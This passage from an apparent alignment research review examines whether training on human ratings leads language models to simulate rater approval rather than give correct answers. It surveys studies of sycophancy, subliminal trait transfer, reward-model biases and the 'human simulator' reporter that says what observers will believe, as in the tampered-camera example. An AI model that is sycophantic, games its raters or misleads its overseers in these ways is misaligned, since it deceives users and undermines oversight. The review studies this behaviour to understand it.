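which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, number lists included, cannot push the student against the change that produced the trait. If the two models start from different weights, Δ no longer describes the difference between them and the argument fails.

On this account, the trait should pass only between models with matching weights, and *Beyond Owls* (2026) supports that. When the student and teacher came from the same model, the student got better at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

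Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report exceptions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained students on number lists from teachers that favoured a particular animal, and varied whether teacher and student began pretraining from the same random weights. They also varied the order of the pretraining data for the Pythia models and its content for OLMo. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did, and the median increase in those students' probability of naming it.

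| Random weights | Pretraining data | Pythia, share of students | Pythia, median increase | OLMo, share of students | OLMo, median increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Same | Different | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Different | Same | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Different | Different | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

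Transfer therefore does not require matching weights, though it is much stronger within the same model. A single test like the one in *Beyond Owls* could easily miss an effect as small as those in the last row. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for matching models when the student learns instead from the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities.

Starting from identical weights does not guarantee strong transfer either. Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment with Pythia models saved partway through pretraining, starting teacher and student from the same saved copy. Transfer was weak in the early copies, even though the teachers had learned their preference almost perfectly, and rose sharply later in pretraining. The simplified argument gives only the direction of the student's movement, so it applies equally to early and late copies. How much of the trait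 the student acquires depends on what pretraining has done to the weights.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model, under its default instruction, on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. The fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same instruction and 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, but Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia with full fine-tuning.

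## Whether pretrained models can already predict human approval cheaply

If a base model can already predict what people will approve, fine-tuning on ratings may only have to connect that prediction to the model's choice of answers. Pretraining would then have done most of the work for the approval-simulating solution. But "simulating human approval" can mean three different abilities:

- Praised writing is producing text in a style that people tend to like.
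- Verdict prediction is working out whether a given rater will approve a given answer.
- Approval-guided choice is using those predictions to decide what to answer, even where the rater is wrong.

In the software raters example, a model that has learned the writing style raters praise might make all its answers tidy and confident, whether or not they are correct. A model that can predict the raters' verdicts could identify wrong answers they would approve and still give the correct ones itself. Only a model that uses predicted approval to choose its answers has the approval-simulating solution.

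A model can judge answers well even if it can't produce them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is much easier than finding one. The model picked the real cycle in 99.3% of new pairs but never generated a correct one. So even good evidence that a base model can predict human verdicts would not show that its own answers follow those predictions.

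### Sycophancy before any human feedback

Sycophancy in a base model might be a sign of approval-guided choice, but researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether base models are sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute. Perez and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2023) ran part of the same test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

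Each item in the test contains a short biography and a question with two options. In one, Alice says she is a language-processing researcher who thinks recent work on open-ended text generation has gone well. She then asks the model whether it agrees that most of this work is on the wrong track. A model that ignored users' opinions would match them about half the time. OpenAI's base models davinci and davinci-002 gave the matching option an average probability of about 54%, and agreement did not grow with model size. Two models that OpenAI had tuned further, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored 95% and 93%. An OpenAI researcher later reported 57% for the GPT-4 base model.

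Two obvious differences in method do not explain the disagreement. Perez and colleagues counted the items on which the matching option was more probable, whereas nostalgebraist averaged the probabilities. A model that gave the matching option a probability of 55% on every item would score 100% by counting and 55% by averaging. But for OpenAI's models, counting gave nearly the same results as averaging. Anthropic's prompt also started the model's reply with "I believe the best answer is". Adding similar words moved davinci from 53.7% to 56.7% and davinci-002 from 53.5% to 52.6%, far too little to close the gap.

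Another suggestion was that Anthropic's models had been tuned before RLHF. In other work, the company had trained models to behave as if they had read fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, which could easily teach agreement. Perez replied that the models in the sycophancy test had not had this training.

Differences in pretraining text are the most plausible remaining explanation, though this is a guess. Perez and colleagues suggested that discussion sites contain many conversations between people with similar views. A base model that continues such a conversation would make the second speaker agree with the first. The score would then measure what kind of conversation the model predicts, which has little to do with approval. OpenAI's pretraining text may have led its models to predict more disagreement. Yao and colleagues also cite Wei and colleagues (2023), who found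 sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters or more, so Anthropic's result is not the only one of its kind.

Newer base models bring a further problem, because text collected from the internet since about late 2023 has included large numbers of ChatGPT conversations. If RLHF made ChatGPT sycophantic, a base model writing a chatbot's replies could imitate that sycophancy. It would have learned the behaviour in pretraining, but the behaviour would originally come from human feedback on ChatGPT. This can't explain the 2022 results, because Anthropic trained those models before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

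*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families at each stage of training. All three base models date from 2024 or later, so imitation of chatbots could have affected them. The table gives the range of sycophancy scores across the families.

| Test | Base models | Released models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a user's opinion (the test by Perez and colleagues) | 71.4–72.1% | 91.7–93.5% |
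| Dropping a correct answer after rebuttals | 59.0–78.4% | 42.6–67.9% |
| Validating users, avoiding direct guidance or accepting their premises | 41.2–52.9% | 74.0–86.8% |

On the opinion test, these base models score about halfway between chance and the released models, but on rebuttals they are more sycophantic than the released models. Whether base models appear sycophantic therefore depends heavily on the test.

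### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

Yao and colleagues argue that part of the confusion comes from counting changed answers. A model changes its answer only if a suggestion outweighs how firmly the model held that answer, so they measure the two separately. The gap is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one:

gap = ln p(own answer) − ln p(suggested answer).

The push is how much the suggestion reduces the gap. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 15%, so the gap is 1.39. A push of 1.5 is enough to change its answer. If a released model starts with probabilities of 90% and 3%, its gap is 3.40, and the same push leaves its answer unchanged. Someone who counted only changed answers would conclude that the released model had resisted the user, although the suggestion reduced the gap by the same amount in both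 models.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 model versions from five families on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Every base model moved towards a claim in the prompt, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from someone unreliable. The post-trained models showed the same ordering of sources. After a bare objection to their answers ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."), base models largely kept them, but every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base model did.

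Deferring to a professor is poor evidence that a model seeks approval, because a professor's opinion is evidence about the right answer. Giving up a correct answer when someone objects without giving a reason looks more like an attempt to please, and base models mostly did not do this.

The rebuttal scores from Yang and colleagues seem to contradict this. Both studies include the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 59% on rebuttals. But successive rebuttals added justifications and then citations, so the model may have treated them as evidence. This can't explain every conflicting result. Yao and colleagues note that Genadi and colleagues (2026) found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged without a supporting argument.

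Looking inside the models has not settled the matter either. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) summarises two studies. One found that the directions behind such responses in OLMo-2 were largely in place only after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The other traced persona directions, including one for sycophancy, back into the pretraining of OLMo-3. The paper itself covers 741 saved versions of models, 504 of them from pretraining.

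### Judging answers without human labels

Predicting verdicts requires a different test, in which a model sees two answers and must pick the one people prefer. Base models are awkward to test this way because they continue text instead of following instructions. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which studies whether models favour their own answers when judging, handles this by including worked examples in the prompt for pretrained judges, which instruction-tuned judges don't need.

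*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no human verdicts. A pretrained model labels a set of examples, with a search procedure that looks for labels the model can predict well from one another. The model then trains on those labels. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, this worked as well for judging assistant answers as training on high-quality reference labels, and better than training on labels from crowdworkers. The same was true on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

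The experiment is therefore evidence that a base model can already recognise good answers without being told which ones they are. It is much weaker evidence that the model can predict when an ordinary rater will approve a bad answer, because the scores measure agreement with the reference labels, and a model that reproduced the crowdworkers' mistakes would have scored lower. The approval-simulating solution depends on predicting those mistakes.

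### The claim that every language model contains a reward model

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the far more general claim that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a reward model. The proof uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain given examples of behaviour.

A language model computes a score f(s, a) for every possible next token a after the text s, and turns these scores into probabilities. Li and colleagues treat each score as an estimate of all the reward still to come if the model writes that token. The reward for the token itself is then its score minus the value of the text it leads to:

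r(s, a) = f(s, a) − α·ln Σ exp(f(s′, a′)/α).

Here s′ is the text after adding a, the sum runs over every possible next token a′, and α is a constant. When these rewards are added up over a whole answer, nearly all the terms cancel, leaving

r(answer) = α·ln p(answer | prompt) + V(prompt).

V(prompt) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the latent reward model gives a higher reward to whichever answer the language model is more likely to write. Suppose a base model is three times as likely to repeat a popular misconception as to give the correct answer. With α = 1, the misconception's reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The proof is mathematically sound, but it relabels probability as reward without showing that people approve more of the more probable answers.

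Li and colleagues prove that the latent reward approximates a true reward, assuming that the training text came from an expert who pursued that reward almost optimally. This assumption may be reasonable for a collection of helpful answers by careful writers. But the people who wrote internet text had many different aims, and they were seldom trying to win a rater's approval.

The guarantee is also loose. The predicted preferences can differ from the true ones by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the answer in tokens and ε is the model's largest error in any log-probability. For 200 tokens, α = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 10, but the difference can never exceed 1. With the same length and α, the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.01.

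*LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the argument and adds that the latent reward is unique. It makes the reward unique by choosing the smallest one that fits the data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can explain the same behaviour.

The experiments are more informative about approval than the proof. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, the latent reward was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four trained reward models. However, the latent reward came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, so the score doesn't measure what pretraining alone provides.

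The latent reward also depended on style. It was right on 86.9% of easy pairs but only 49.4% of hard ones, where the worse answer has the more elaborate presentation. This is no better than guessing, and three of the four trained reward models did worse on the hard pairs. A judge who rewards presentation prefers the wrong answer in these pairs, much like the software raters.

Instructions could change whose preferences the latent reward followed. In one experiment, the prompt described one of four fields, and the test pairs reflected preferences typical of each field. With instructions for academic work, the reward was right on 76.9% of academic pairs and 52.6% of entertainment pairs. With instructions for entertainment, the figures were 30.4% and 72.1%. This result comes closest to predicting a particular audience's verdicts, and it required only a short description of the audience. But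 this model, too, had already been trained to follow instructions.

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning on its own latent reward, and its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. Training with random rewards has also raised this model's mathematics scores, so the improvement is not good evidence that the latent reward contains useful judgement.

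### Reading a reward from probabilities or from representations

Razin and colleagues compare two kinds of trained reward model that use the same language model, preference data and loss but compute the reward differently.

- An explicit reward model multiplies the language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer, h(x, y), by a list of trained weights u. The reward is u · h(x, y).
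- An implicit reward model uses the probability of the answer. The reward is β·ln[p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)], where p_ref is the probability before this training and β is a constant.

Before training, p and p_ref are the same, so the implicit reward is zero for every answer. It measures what preference training has changed, unlike the latent reward of Li and colleagues, which uses no reference model and needs no preference data.

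Implicit reward models often generalise worse than explicit ones. The reason is easiest to see with one-token answers. Suppose people prefer "Yes" to "No" in the training data. The model scores each token by multiplying a representation of the prompt by that token's own row of weights. If the representations are fixed, training on this pair changes only the rows for "Yes" and "No". The scores for "Sure" and "Never" stay the same, so the implicit reward can't rank one above the other. An explicit reward model can, if the representation of "Sure" resembles that of "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, an implicit reward model has exactly 50% accuracy on answers made of tokens that weren't in the training answers, however well the representations are organised.

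Longer answers can make the problem worse. Raising the probability of one wording takes probability away from the alternatives, including those with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models to prefer four ways of expressing agreement over four ways of expressing disagreement. Both were perfect on the original wordings, and the explicit models were also perfect on paraphrases, but the implicit models were right on only about 2% of them.

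The next table shows their accuracy in more realistic tests, averaged over six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
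| Mathematics | Mathematics in different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models had trouble with new wording but not especially with new subjects. After training on chat, they were 10 points better than explicit models on mathematics and code, a gap that Razin and colleagues do not fully explain.

These results suggest that a base model might hold the information needed to predict approval in its representations. The explicit models could generalise to new wording because the representations already grouped answers by meaning. In the agreement experiment, even representations from base models were enough to sort about 97% of the paraphrased pairs correctly. A base model's probabilities may therefore be a poor indicator of which verdicts it could learn to predict. However, recognising agreement is much easier than predicting a rater's mistakes,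 and every reward model in the comparison still needed preference data to learn which answers to prefer.

### Measuring the cost of a behaviour given the model

How much information a behaviour needs on top of a pretrained model is its conditional cost. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it as the length of a computer program. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ,

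C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

Without access to the model, the amount required is C(T, δ), and the difference between the two amounts is the information the model contains about the task.

They use this definition to clarify the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that language models learn nearly all their knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches them which format to use. Its supporters had pointed out that fine-tuning can work with few examples, that it can change few weights, and that a good prompt can sometimes replace it, all of which are ways of writing a short program. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program given a pretrained model, but a very long one without it.

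Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs of each kind, some containing a prompt, some training examples, and some a small set of weight changes. They used the model to compress the text in the prompts and examples. As with the labels in Voita and Titov's probing method, a token takes fewer bits when the model assigns it a higher probability, so text that resembles the pretraining data adds little to the program's length.

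The programs were often very short:

- On school mathematics, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%.
- A program of about 151 kilobytes brought the same model to 78.4%, and much longer ones barely improved on this.
- For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.
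- For following instructions, all the models reached their best scores with programs of a little over 1.25 megabytes.

Pretraining made these scores possible. With random weights, the best score any program achieved for Olmo3-7B on school mathematics was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. But the last part of the improvement could require a large program. After pretraining alone, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score in mathematics. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training included the training data for both the mathematics and the instruction tasks, which may partly explain why shorter programs were enough.

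Critics of the hypothesis had found that models often keep improving with much more fine-tuning, which seems to show that fine-tuning adds more than a format. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the length of the program needed depends on the target score, so a task that needs only a short program to reach 72% can need a long one to reach 90%. This makes the hypothesis more precise but also harder to refute, because they do not specify how short the program must be, or how high the score, for a task to count as superficial.

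All the measured lengths are upper limits, because no general method can find the shortest program and someone may always discover a shorter one. Upper limits alone aren't enough to rank two tasks by the length of their shortest programs given the pretrained model. C(T, δ) is also hard to estimate without a pretrained model, so the experiments can't determine how much information about a task pretraining supplied.

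### Comparing the two solutions

Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not measure the cost of predicting approval, but their definition makes it possible to state the comparison exactly. For the software raters, let the score on the intended task be the share of questions the model answers correctly, and let the score on the approval task be the share of its answers that the raters approve. A program that always answers correctly gets 98% approval, so

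C(approval, 98% | θ) ≤ C(intended, 100% | θ).

Reaching 98% approval can never take more resources than answering everything correctly. A program that predicts approval fairly well with few resources is therefore no evidence for the approval-simulating solution, because it might succeed entirely by recognising correct answers. The reward models described above were right on roughly 50% to 75% of general preference pairs. At that level, we can't tell from the score alone whether a model has learned what raters get wrong.

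The two solutions differ only above 98% agreement with the raters. To exceed that, a program that answers correctly would need an addition that identifies the raters' mistakes. Listing which 200 of the 10,000 questions they got wrong takes about 1,400 bits, or seven bits per mistake, but the list is useless for new questions. A general rule might fit in a sentence, such as "raters choose the tidier answer when checking would mean running the code." If the model assigns that sentence a reasonably high probability, encoding it could take less than 100 bits.

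The argument also works in reverse. A program that predicts the raters perfectly could answer correctly if it also had a short rule for undoing their mistakes. So neither program needs to be longer than the other plus a correction. If pretraining makes both corrections short, the two programs are similar in length, and either could be the shorter one.

Pretraining surely makes both human approval and the truth easier to predict, so evidence about approval alone doesn't show which is easier. The experiment with self-generated labels gives some evidence that pretraining helps with predicting the truth. A program that uses that method doesn't need to be given any labels, whereas one that reproduces crowdworkers' mistakes needs examples or a description of them. But widely shared opinions, right or wrong, also predict one another well, so a search for labels that do this might find those opinions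 instead of the truth on questions where the two differ.

Knowing which of the two solutions has the shorter description given the pretrained model would not be enough to predict which one training finds. That length measures how much information has to be added to the model, and gradient descent may have no easy way to add it. For example, the hidden set in a parity of six out of 40 bits takes only 22 bits to write down, but gradient descent from random weights needs on the order of 100 million examples to find it. In RLHF, a policy that a one-sentence prompt would produce may still get little reinforcement if the model hardly ever follows that policy without the prompt.

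## What training on human approval selects

Which solution training favours depends on how difficult each is to learn from the pretrained model and how much better the approval-simulating solution fits the raters' mistakes. Christiano and colleagues isolate the effect of difficulty by assuming that the labels contain no mistakes, so a direct translator and a human simulator do equally well on the training questions. If the training objective also includes a penalty, for example on complexity or computing time, training favours whichever has the lower penalty.

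### Why simulating a person might be simpler

Christiano and colleagues model the predictor's knowledge and a person's knowledge as two Bayes nets, sets of variables linked by probabilities. A direct translator has to specify how each human concept corresponds to the predictor's variables, while a human simulator has to specify the entire human net, including how its concepts relate, and a way to draw conclusions from it. So the direct translator looks simpler at first.

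But the translation can keep getting longer as the predictor grows, while the human net stays the same size. Suppose the predictor represents a room as low-level physics, and someone asks how many people are in it. The translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid objects and finally people. With enough steps like these, translating becomes more complex than simulating a person. *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists the conditions that make the problem especially hard, including a severe mismatch between the two sets of concepts and a human net simpler than the predictor's.

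Better labels may not solve the problem. Suppose the labels come from the person who operates the vault rather than someone watching the footage. The operator has picked one of a hundred software flaws to exploit, and an observer might never think of that one. A reporter that simulates the observer now makes mistakes in training. A reporter that checks for all hundred flaws avoids those mistakes, but it still fails when an attack relies on physics that no human understands.

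These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails, even if that situation is unlikely. Their counterexamples are a reason to doubt that simplicity guarantees honest answers, but they don't show how often RLHF produces the wrong policy.

### Why speed might favour translation

A human simulator has to run inference in the human net to answer even one question, while a direct translator may only need to look up something the predictor has already computed. A penalty on computing time might therefore favour the direct translator.

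Suppose simulation takes 1,000 steps per question, and translation takes 10 steps for a small predictor but 5,000 for a huge one. Simulation is then faster for the huge predictor. But if the questions are so hard that simulation needs 100,000 steps to match translation's accuracy, translation is faster, because it reuses results the predictor has already computed. This advantage could persist as predictors grow.

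Christiano and colleagues reply that the training questions may not be hard enough. If a simulator can answer them all with a modest, fixed amount of computation, translation will still be slower than simulation when the predictor is large enough. Extremely hard questions don't necessarily help, since both reporters could fail to read an encrypted message, for example. The data would need to include questions that are hard for the simulator but easy for the translator, and switching to translation would have to save more time than any other change to the simulator. They still consider this approach more promising than a penalty on complexity.

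A related proposal penalises reporters for using variables that the predictor computes late. This penalises the simulator, which needs the predicted footage, because the predictor computes that last. In the counterexample, a robber tampers with the camera so well that no viewer could notice, and will steal the diamond only if the theft would go undetected. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, that is enough to determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter can answer earlier by saying "safe" as soon as the predictor's variables show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

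Ordinary RLHF doesn't explicitly penalize computation within each token, and a standard transformer does roughly the same amount of computation per token whichever policy it follows. Speed could still matter indirectly, because the computation has to fit into a fixed number of layers.

### Concepts learned from text

The mismatch between human and machine concepts may be much smaller for a language model than for a predictor that represents everything in terms of physics. People wrote most of the model's training text using their own concepts, so representing those concepts in a form that is easy to put into words should help the model predict it. For example, text about software often describes a bug next to the code that contains it. If the model already connects the description to the code, it has little more to learn in order to answer honestly.

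Christiano and colleagues accept that large language models may mostly use human concepts. But they think translation could already be complex, because researchers can't interpret much of what happens inside these models. Models' concepts could also drift from human ones as models surpass people, since the concepts most useful for prediction may not be the ones people use.

Pretraining also supplies much of the model of humans that a simulator needs, so learning human concepts in pretraining doesn't by itself make the intended solution simpler than the simulator.

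### What the raters' mistakes are worth

Suppose raters compare 10,000 pairs of answers and choose the worse answer in 100 of them, an error rate of 1%. A calibrated intended solution gives the better answer a 99% probability of winning each comparison. If a label with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, as in the description lengths used for probes, then

- each of the 9,900 correct labels costs 0.0145 bits, or 144 bits in total;
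- each of the 100 mistakes costs 6.64 bits, or 664 bits in total.

Treating the mistakes as noise therefore takes about 808 extra bits, or 0.081 bits per comparison. Predicting every mistake would save these bits, so by this measure it is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than 808 bits to the policy's description.

No rule can predict random mistakes, and listing the 100 in the training data takes about 803 bits, plus a few more to state how many there are, so memorising them saves almost no bits. A rule that predicts only some of the mistakes can be worth adding if it is short. Suppose 50 of the mistakes fall among 200 comparisons in which the worse answer looks tidier and checking would require running code. A policy that gives the worse answer a 25% chance in those comparisons, and a 0.5% chance elsewhere, shortens the encoding from 808 bits to 615, so the rule saves bits overall if it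 takes fewer than 193 to describe.

A third possible policy follows a simple cue that usually goes with approval, such as length or a confident style, without working out the correct answer or modeling the raters. The table compares all three policies under assumed description lengths, given the pretrained model: 50 bits for the cue, 1,000 for the intended solution and 2,500 for an approval-simulating solution that predicts every rater mistake. The cue agrees with the raters 90% of the time. Each total is the length of the policy plus the number of bits needed to encode the labels using that policy.

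| Comparisons | Simple cue | Intended solution | Approval-simulating solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 519 bits | 1,081 bits | 2,500 bits |
| 10,000 | 4,740 bits | 1,808 bits | 2,500 bits |
| 100,000 | 46,950 bits | 9,079 bits | 2,500 bits |

The cue has the shortest total when there is little data, the intended solution has it from about 2,400 comparisons, and the approval-simulating solution has it from about 18,600. Collecting more ratings with the same predictable mistakes can therefore make the outcome worse. If simulating raters took only 500 bits, the intended solution would never have the shortest total.

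However, the parity results show that gradient descent does not minimise description length, so these totals measure only how strongly the data support each policy. A large network can memorise random mistakes even when doing so saves no bits.

### When students copy a supervisor's mistakes

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied a similar problem with a small language model as the rater. Stronger student models trained on the small model's labels, including the wrong ones. Surprisingly, the strongest students copied these mistakes less than smaller students did.

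The paper also tested three kinds of mistakes in artificial experiments with linear probes. In the first, the supervisor used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly. In the second, correct labels were changed at random. The third added random changes to labels that the student could otherwise reproduce. The paper concludes that the structure of the mistakes matters a great deal, as well as how many there are.

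For example, if a supervisor ignores half of the student's features, a student that ignores the same features can match the supervisor's label on every new example. No student can do that if the supervisor makes the same number of mistakes at random.

The encouraging finding that strong students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes may not apply when the supervisors are human raters. Small language models make mistakes because of their limited capacity, and a much stronger model may have no simple way to reproduce those mistakes. People's misconceptions and tastes appear throughout pretraining text, so they may be much easier for a language model to imitate.

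### Predictable mistakes in human preferences

Human preferences contain patterns that a model could learn. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. A simple statistical model used these features to predict people's choices correctly on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

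Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, although no single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers. If a feature shifted every choice from 50–50 to 56–44, knowing it would save about 156 bits when encoding the results of 15,000 comparisons, so even a modest bias can be worth learning if the rule is short.

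Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions to test what happens when truth and persuasion conflict. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. A sycophantic answer argued for the misconception, a basic truthful answer only rejected it, and a helpful truthful answer explained why it was wrong. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than the basic truthful one 95% of the time. It usually scored the helpful truthful answer higher than the sycophantic one, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher in 45% of cases.

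Crowdworkers made the same mistake in over 35% of cases for the hardest misconceptions. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so the test measured whether a convincing argument misled them, not whether they enjoyed flattery. The test was also unusually hard, because each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Such answers resemble what strong optimisation might find, but the results don't show how often ordinary ratings reward falsehoods.

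Training against the reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's opinion and to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. It changed factual answers to match a user's belief about as often as before. When the researchers instead sampled up to 32 answers from another model and kept the highest-scoring one, repeating mistakes and changing factual answers both became less common.

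Adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's prompt made the model select less sycophantic answers. It could therefore distinguish truthful answers from sycophantic ones in at least some cases where it had preferred the sycophantic answer. That a short instruction was enough suggests that judging truthfulness required little extra information. Training on preferences had still produced a reward model that did not always use this ability.

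### Correct labels can still produce the wrong judge

Reward models can learn the wrong policy even when the training labels are mostly correct. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-30B to judge which of two answers better follows an instruction. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets. In some pairs, the two sets covered very different subjects. Others tested for a particular failure, such as preferring a human-like mistake.

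A model trained to judge Python programs was right on 84% of questions about American history, but models that generalised well across subjects could fail badly in other tests. The table compares the fine-tuned reward model with a rule that always picks the answer to which the base model assigns the higher probability. The last column shows the accuracy the model can reach when trained for the test task.

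| Training task | Test | Reward model | More probable answer | Trained for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-pattern puzzles in text | Questions that invite human logical mistakes | 13% | 37% | 100% |
| Python programs | Requests for a wrong answer | 42% | 18% | 95% |
| Mathematics | Instructions that come with a bribe to disobey | 46% | 48% | 92% |
| Python programs | Questions that invite misconceptions | 59% | 41% | 94% |
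| Visual-pattern puzzles in text | Users' mistakes about who wrote a poem | 94% | 52% | 97% |

In the bribe test, an instruction might be to write an answer that isn't in capital letters, with a note that a reply in capitals would earn $100. The better answer ignores the money, though a person might well take it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the reward models favored answers that a familiar kind of person on the internet might give, rather than answers that followed instructions.

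The reward models also made many of the same mistakes as the rule that picks the more probable answer. Their choices matched the rule's on 70% of test examples but were correct on only 66%. This is surprising because a reward model's final layer starts with random weights, so it has no built-in preference for probable text. Clymer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning picks up features that are common in pretraining text, though they describe their evidence as weak.

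If they are right, pretraining influenced the result even though the labels gave the model no incentive to predict raters' mistakes. The resulting judge isn't quite an approval-simulating solution, because it follows a familiar persona rather than the people who supplied the labels. The fine-tuning data mattered too. The reward model trained on puzzles almost always resisted the users' mistakes about poems, but the same base model trained on a mixture of general instructions and exam questions did worse on this test than the rule that picks the more probable answer.

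For most pairs of training and test sets, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the test set completely changed how the model generalised. Length was an exception. When the better training answers were shorter, the model kept preferring short answers even after 65 examples favoured longer ones. Its training loss fell almost to zero, so it may have memorised those 65. In the bit calculation, a length rule with 65 exceptions needs about 305 bits to encode the labels alone. A better rule might well have needed fewer, but the model did not learn one.

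All these tests used tasks that people can judge, so a model could do well by imitating good human judgement. They can't show what a reward model learns to do when people can't judge the answer.

### Biases that remain in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a public ranking. To measure sycophancy, they used only questions that each model answered correctly on its own, and added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred it 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. The highest rate came from an older model, but one of the newer models reached 58%.

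Length and style also influenced the scores. The older model gave higher scores to long answers to school mathematics problems. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove this bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, even when those answers were wrong. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Scores also depended on how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models, although this explained only about 1% of the variation on average.

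Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias by subtracting one direction from the reward model's internal representation. For length, they averaged the representations of long correct answers, subtracted the average for short correct answers and scaled the difference to length one. If p is this direction and h the representation of an answer, the corrected representation is

h − (p · h)p.

This removes the part of h that lies along p. In the older model, it reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate set of answers. It also reduced the bias against uncertainty and a preference for options in certain positions, with little loss of overall accuracy.

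This linear correction did not fix sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. A user's suggestion is often useful evidence, so a reward model may represent agreement and correctness in overlapping ways. The result shows that removing a simple cue such as length can leave a more complex approval-related bias in place, but it doesn't rule out that training could separate agreement from correctness.

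### From biased labels to biased policies

A bias in a reward model matters most if the language model trained on its scores acquires it too. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (*From Constitutions to Control*, 2026) tested whether this happens by adding a known bias to preference labels. The task was to recommend one of two occupations to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. Whenever a label favoured the less stereotypical choice, the researchers reversed it with a set probability. They trained reward models on the altered labels, used those models to select answers, and fine-tuned language models on the selected answers.

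With standard neural reward models, more bias in the labels produced many more stereotypical recommendations. The effect also appeared in film recommendations, which were not part of the training, so the language models had learned more than a list of altered job labels. Gender stereotypes are common in human text, so a pretrained model probably needs little extra information to apply them.

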